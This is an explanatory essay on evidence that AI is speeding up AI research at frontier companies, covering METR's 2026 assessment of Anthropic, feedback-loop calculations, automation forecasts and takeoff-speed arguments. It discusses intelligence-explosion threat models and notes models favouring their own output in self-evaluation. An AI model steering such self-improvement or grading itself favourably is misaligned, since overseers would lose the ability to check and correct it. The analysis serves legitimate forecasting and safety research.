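The figure of about two comes from an assessment that METR published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team worked only from records and interviews, and according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it did not ask to try the unreleased models.

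The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. If a point on AECI equals a point on Epoch's index, effective compute used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows nearly ninetyfold.

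The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to fit them. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

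The case for a lasting speedup also depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results of the public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. Adding them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. But a jump may still explain part of the change. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart using only the largest family of models at each time. A jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before matched the data quite well.

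Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later pace on the chart look faster. The benchmarks are close to saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer differ enough to compare them well.

Most of the METR team judged, from the index and all the other evidence they had seen, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches such forecasts, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

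### How much of the acceleration AI has caused

A faster pace is evidence of recursive self-improvement only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR estimates that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

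The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said some experiments never used to happen because coding a single idea could take up to two days. With AI, the researchers try far more ideas.

More ideas need more compute to test them, however, and this is the basis of an objection by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which

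software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose software progress becomes three times as fast. If research compute stays on its previous trend, AI must have multiplied the researchers' labour by 7.4. But a company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If labour and research compute rose together, each would only need to triple, and 45% of the gain would come from compute. Reducing METR's 80% by that proportion leaves 44% for AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

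METR's confidence about training compute does not resolve this objection, because research compute can grow at a different rate. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, and no public figures show how quickly the company's research compute grew. The phrase "caused by AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for the whole gain. But self-sustaining acceleration must continue without growth in computing hardware, so any test for it has to count the effect of the extra chips separately.

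Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation goes backwards from the doubled pace to the work of individual researchers:

1. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If only algorithms have sped up, they must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Had each supplied half of past growth, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
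2. Better algorithms take both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

A tenfold gain in this sense is much more than a tenfold increase in staff. It means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking. Cotra notes that the result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. But step 2 assumes that compute for experiments did not also speed up. If Tadepalli is right that it did, the required gain in labour is much smaller, and the match with the staff's estimate may be a coincidence.

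### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

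METR was able to disclose where a redaction affected a conclusion. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. The assessment is still the best evidence available, since nobody else outside a leading company has published a study based on comparable access. But readers can check little beyond the AECI trend for themselves, and that trend alone is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling.

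### Anthropic's August risk report

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

The version METR read in private was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

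The difference matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to this number. According to Cotra, acceleration counts as dramatic under the company's policy when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a public share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

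METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than the assessment, which was published the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Current measurements can be off by several tenths in either direction, so they can't show whether a company is above or below two.

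### Code, agents and experiments

The companies' other figures describe how much work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Merged code has passed review and become part of the company's software. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

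Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code measure only quantity, and AI tends to make code so easy to produce that people ask for things they would not have written by hand. More code also takes longer to review, and review becomes the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. Code that passes tests may still not be good enough to use. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests. Anthropic's staff do think Claude's code has improved, from somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 to roughly as good by the time of the report, though not all of them agree.

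Thomas Kwa of METR argues in the same collection that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. The effect on the company's progress could still be smaller, for the reasons already given.

Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has a motive to look advanced, but also some motive to look safe, which would favour lower figures.

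OpenAI published similar data in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which measures how long agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

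These are measures of input, and an agent may spend an hour doing what takes a person a day or doing something useless. OpenAI also counts experiments, and in August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since its records began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute grew a great deal over the same period, so the rise could have happened with much less help from AI. Falling demand for technical help may be better evidence of AI's effect. Researchers have been posting fewer requests for help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came. Apparently agents now fix many of these problems.

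OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The classifier left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may well be the ones where success is hardest to define.

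A follow-up in November shows how uneven the agents' abilities are. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The average across tasks is a poor guide to how fast research as a whole can go, because it still has to wait for the parts that agents do badly.

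Progress on this real work also seems slower than progress on benchmarks. Naam finds that the length of tasks agents inside OpenAI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's time horizon predict.

### Why people misjudge their own speedup

The largest estimates of the speedup come from asking people. The twelvefold figure is an average from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who voted with emoji reactions on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

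The fourfold figure comes from a more careful poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams about how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what this answer would imply. On a strict reading, Anthropic would do as well without AI if each of its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely at the time.

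People's own reports of how much AI speeds them up can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. The classic example is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

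By early 2026, METR (2026) had new data suggesting that newer models speed developers up, unlike in the earlier trial. But the follow-up trial had become less reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might be randomly assigned to do those tasks without it. The study missed much of the work with the largest gains, so its estimate is probably a lower bound. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made the problem worse. The speedup is therefore hard to measure, since self-reports probably overstate it and the best alternative now understates it.

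Even an accurate report of time saved can mislead about how much value AI adds. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value, meaning what a person's team or managers would find useful. Speed gains look larger when people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were hardly worth doing before. Anthropic gives an example, though it doesn't draw this conclusion. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Time saved can also understate AI's value when AI lets people do more valuable work in the same number of hours.

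Companies have used weak surveys to support important claims. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. The survey's sample was small, its answer options were coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

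Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by counting discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an increase in the rate of discovery in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records aren't enough to determine how much AI speeds up AI research, because companies keep many of their best results secret.

### Doing the research and choosing it

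The best measurements come from tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup is hard to exaggerate because it is timed and the code must still pass the same checks. But the test covers a small part of AI research, and a 52-fold gain on a toy program doesn't mean that anyone could make a real training run 52 times as fast.

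In a second experiment, Anthropic gave agents more freedom and asked them how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. The agents devised all their experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

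AI does worse on tasks without a predefined score. In the 2026 "shadow evaluations", the experiment on unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites, the papers' authors rejected the AI versions. These authors are not neutral judges of work that competes with their own, but they know the difficulties of the research better than anyone else.

Epoch AI's November 2026 test of models on its own work provides similar evidence. None of the six models that Epoch graded by hand met its standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in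 a system meant to judge its own research. However, the test applied one organisation's standard to a handful of tasks, and two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

Anthropic has tried to measure models' research judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the scores do not show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The rise is better evidence that models' judgment is improving, unless newer models have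 simply become better at writing suggestions that Claude likes.

People appear to be handing larger pieces of work to AI. Anthropic later reported that Claude did 26% of the company's internal research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure depends on what the company counts as high-level supervision, and it measures a share of the work, not a speedup. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work, the rest may go no faster than before. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote in August 2026. This is weak evidence that people do all the planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

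Skill at choosing research directions is hard to measure because a bad choice may take a year to show, whereas a mistake in debugging shows up within hours. Nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out, and a company makes so few of these choices that even a good record could be luck. The most direct evidence is the opinion of people who work with the models. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

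## Whether the present feedback loop can sustain itself

An acceleration in AI progress is self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in staff and chips. AI can double a company's pace of progress without meeting that condition, and Anthropic was also hiring and adding chips in 2026. Three calculations from the autumn of 2026 drew on much of the same evidence and reached very different conclusions. One puts the feedback loop at a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself, another puts it at between a tenth and a fifth, and the third extrapolates to superintelligence within a year.

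### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues trace a single improvement around the loop. A more capable model adds to a company's research effort, the extra effort makes algorithms more efficient, and better algorithms make the next model more capable. The strength of the loop is the product of three terms:

strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability.

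The threshold is 1, as it is for *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. Above 1, progress speeds up without more people or chips, and below 1, each round of improvement yields less than the last.

The return to research is *r*, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of points that a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they calculate the value needed to meet the condition, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

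They then roughly estimate the actual figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's research staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6.

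Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only what people produce, and research needs chips as well. Under Redwood Research's formula, which Tadepalli uses, making researchers four times as fast without more chips speeds up research by a factor of only 2.15, or about 5% per point.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, each of those nine would have added enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the returns are rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

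The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If research effort triples each year, the range of published estimates gives these results:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

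This calculation covers only software. Better models also earn more money, which buys more chips and data for the next models. This second loop could help sustain an acceleration if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly.

### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, cites the same model but argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If the threshold is 15%, each point on the index now makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive. Over 16 points, research would become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, not four times.

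Such a low figure was a reasonable estimate in the spring of 2026. When Anthropic published its staff survey, Redwood Research guessed that AI helped the company about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. With that guess, the formula of Cunningham and colleagues implies that the loop is about six times too weak to sustain itself, or ten times if labour is only 55% of what research needs. So most of the difference between the two conclusions could come from one disputed number, the productivity of researchers who use AI.

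Naam gives several reasons to expect a weak loop. AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but real research is messier than benchmarks. Very large gains on impressive-looking measures have brought much smaller gains in useful work. Companies have also needed exponentially more resources just to keep progress at the same pace. As ideas get harder to find, much of AI's help may go into maintaining that pace.

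In November Naam added data on real work inside two companies. Extrapolating from METR's measurements suggests that by September the best models should have completed 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's comparison implies that the tasks completed at that rate were actually about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. This is good evidence against forecasts that treat the time horizon as a measure of how much research AI can do alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an agent that fails at half of its long tasks can still save a researcher a great deal of time if the failures are easy to spot, and because some of the tasks may have been impossible.

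Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### What METR's finding changes

Both calculations predate METR's November report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The finding is a bigger problem for Naam, who argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. By Redwood Research's formulas, researchers who work 1.55 times as fast speed up overall progress by less than 20%. Even if AI caused only half of the acceleration at Anthropic, it sped up progress there by more than twice that much. The lowest estimates of the loop's strength therefore look too low for Anthropic, though they could still be right for OpenAI and Google, where Naam's data come from. Naam calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to have withheld the most compelling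 evidence.

The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues fits the finding better, because a loop can double the pace of progress without being able to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is 0.5, each gain from new staff or chips leads to a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. A loop of constant strength *s* eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*), so progress settles at twice its old pace when *s* is 0.5 and at ten times when *s* is 0.9. The pace grows without limit only if *s* reaches 1.

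The doubling at Anthropic is therefore about what a loop of strength 0.5 would produce, but only if the pace of progress has already settled and the loop's strength is constant. If progress is still speeding up, the loop may be stronger than 0.5.

The productivity gain per point doesn't seem to have jumped either. Anthropic's models were improving by about 29 points a year on its own version of the index. Even if researchers had become ten times as productive within that year, which is close to what the staff's informal polls suggest, the gain would be about 8% a point, because the models had also improved much more than before. As with the 9%, the figure for the latest models could be higher than this average.

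Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each stage of the loop and concludes that the effect of capability on research labour looks much stronger than he had thought. Anthropic reached roughly twice the pace without running short of compute for experiments, which counts against the strictest views of that bottleneck, though compute could still become scarce later. He adds that people who doubt that AI caused the speedup should raise their estimate of the return to research, since something in the loop must be stronger than expected.

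That last step leaves out the possibility that extra chips explain part of the speedup, without any part of the loop being stronger. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before. Overall, Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but thinks it only moderately more likely than before that an explosion would follow.

### Superintelligence within a year

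Cotra draws the most dramatic conclusion from METR's finding, working backwards from the doubled pace to a roughly tenfold speedup of researchers' labour. In her calculation, if AI has made overall progress *S* times as fast, and algorithms used to supply a share *a* of progress, then algorithms must now improve 1 + (*S* − 1)/*a* times as fast. If labour has weight *w* in research and compute for experiments grows at the same rate as before, labour must have sped up by a factor of that number raised to the power 1/*w*. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

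| Overall speedup caused by AI | Share of past progress from algorithms | Weight of labour in research | Speedup of labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | half | 0.5 | 9 |
| 2 | two thirds | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 2 | two thirds | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | two thirds | 0.3 | 21 |
| 1.7 | two thirds | 0.55 | 3.7 |
| 1.3 | two thirds | 0.55 | 2.0 |

The first two rows are the ends of Cotra's range. The third is Redwood Research's central case, and the next two use weights Redwood considers somewhat plausible. The last row uses the lowest speedup that METR said would not have surprised its team.

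Cotra's final figure of about 10 also allows for ideas getting harder to find, and she calls it very uncertain. All the rows assume that the company did not speed up its growth in research compute.

The one-year conclusion depends more on the next step, in which Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers further, so that they build still better AI sooner. If this compounds, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But without extra people or chips, it keeps compounding only if the strength of the loop is above 1, which is disputed. A doubled pace can't establish that, since a loop with a strength of 0.5 would also double the pace.

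At the recent pace, the next 29 points on Anthropic's index would take a year. If the pace doubled after every 29 points, the following steps would take six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many steps would fit into two years. Superintelligence within one year would require faster compounding than this, or would have to be only a few dozen points away. If the pace stayed constant, two years would bring 58 points, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even a loop that never sustains itself could therefore lead to very capable AI.

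The steps also can't keep getting shorter unless every part of the loop gets faster, including training and testing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time to complete each loop rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential.

Early automation does not depend on compounding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which the company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. By their reading of METR's report, AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even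 in their most aggressive model.

Lifland and colleagues project a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if progress continues at its recent rate. Extrapolating the staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. A third method, in which each point on the index keeps adding more to research productivity than the last, gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. The methods roughly agree, but several start from the same estimate for a single company, so an error in that estimate would affect them together.

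### Why experts read the same evidence differently

More data may not end the disagreement. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed, and the report describes four:

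- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more of the research, overcomes each bottleneck and multiplies productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the research here too, but the returns are too low for the gains to compound, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, while others that it can't do hold back the whole process. The name comes from a rule about the limits of speeding up one part of a computer system.
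- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Each side can explain away evidence against its view. In 2025, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools and expected a rapid catch-up. Similarly, a rise in the share of tasks that AI automates can be read as the start of an explosion, or as a sign that AI is running out of tasks that are easy to specify and check.

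The reactions to METR's report followed this pattern. A doubled pace fits all four pictures, at least for a while. Toner and colleagues therefore warn that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

Some of the indicators they propose would still help to tell the two pictures apart. The pie is expanding if people at AI companies keep moving into new kinds of research work, but Amdahl's law is the better description if they are stuck with the same few tasks while everything else waits for them. Companies could also publish how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, which would show how far they trust its judgment. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering through running experiments to proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy, both of which full automation requires.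 Anthropic's later test of research judgment is a small step towards filling that gap.

None of this would distinguish an explosion from a fizzle, since AI does more and more of the research in both. To tell them apart, outsiders need values for the terms in the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask companies to disclose how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would be direct evidence on whether compute is about to become the bottleneck.

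### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of the changes, and *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains one of them. Patel then brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who led the study of returns to research in chess software and other fields, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The table also includes forecasts by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (cited by Cunningham and colleagues), and Benjamin Todd (quoted by Mowshowitz).

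| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Anthropic's research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months |
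| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than 50% likely |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than 50% chance before 2029 of an explosion leading to AI better than any human expert |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same; median date for full automation 2040 |

The forecasts are for different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. An AI that could build its successor might still take longer than people would, and a company could automate all its research without an intelligence explosion following. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

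Most of the November forecasts also rely on METR's report, so they do not independently confirm one another. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier, and that many should have moved them months before, when the companies were already describing how fast they were progressing. He also worries that some people are overreacting. Some older forecasts now look too cautious. In August 2025 METR asked experts how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and their median answer was 20%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 8%. Just over a year later, growth at one company had already roughly doubled.

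## How fast an explosion would run and how soon it would reach the wider world

An intelligence explosion could be fast but stop early, or it could go very far inside AI companies while the rest of the world changed slowly. How fast AI improves, how far it improves and how soon the effects reach everyone else are therefore separate questions. This topic is usually called takeoff speed, but strictly that term means only how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence.

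### Fast and gradual takeoff

Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, arguing that it would gain little until the returns on self-improvement passed a threshold, and then a great deal in a short time. The world just before an explosion could therefore look ordinary. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for a gradual takeoff. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. AI a little short of superintelligence would transform the economy and the military balance before superintelligence arrived. This view is commonly called "slow takeoff", which is misleading because the view implies that AI will have large effects sooner than it would in a fast takeoff.

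*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes a prediction Christiano made to test the disagreement. He predicts that world output will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so he and Yudkowsky disagree more about how likely it is than about whether it is possible.

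The evidence up to late 2026 does not fully fit either view. Models have improved in many small steps at several companies, as Christiano expected. But no economic boom has begun, although several forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might automate AI research before most other jobs because the research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place at companies that know their own work better than anyone else's. An explosion could then begin in a world that still looked ordinary, even if AI had improved smoothly.

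Smooth progress can also be very fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. He describes an earlier model by Davidson that predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all. The model predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year.

### How many years of progress could fit into one

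Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They define that point as AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. The company's computing power then stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks. The simulations draw three main quantities at random from wide ranges:

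| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace | about 10 years |

Davidson and Houlden's results give a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten would. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. They assume that software supplied half of recent progress, so three years of total progress would take six years' worth of software improvements. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

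At the median values, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump, when 900 times as much labour suddenly becomes available, and little comes from the feedback loop. The equations imply that software efficiency at first doubles every 11 days instead of every three months, an eightfold speed-up. The doubling time then falls only to about 10 days before *r* drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. Three years of progress take about 11 months, and by the end each doubling takes a month. If the initial speed-up were fourfold, the same progress would take almost two years.

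The size of the jump is largely a matter of judgment. Researchers asked about it directly gave estimates that imply a tenfold speedup of software progress, while a simple economic model gives fifteenfold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI will already have found some of the easiest improvements. Anthropic's doubled pace in 2026 suggests that part of the jump may come before full automation. Davidson and Houlden call their model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments never caps research.

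Chan and colleagues reach a similar-looking result by a different method. They first estimate the size of the AI workforce from tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models in one set of tests used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current models.

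They estimate speed without that number, starting from the recent pace, at which software's training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. They then apply the Jones model with averages from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. In this model, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress reaches ten times its recent pace after eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months.

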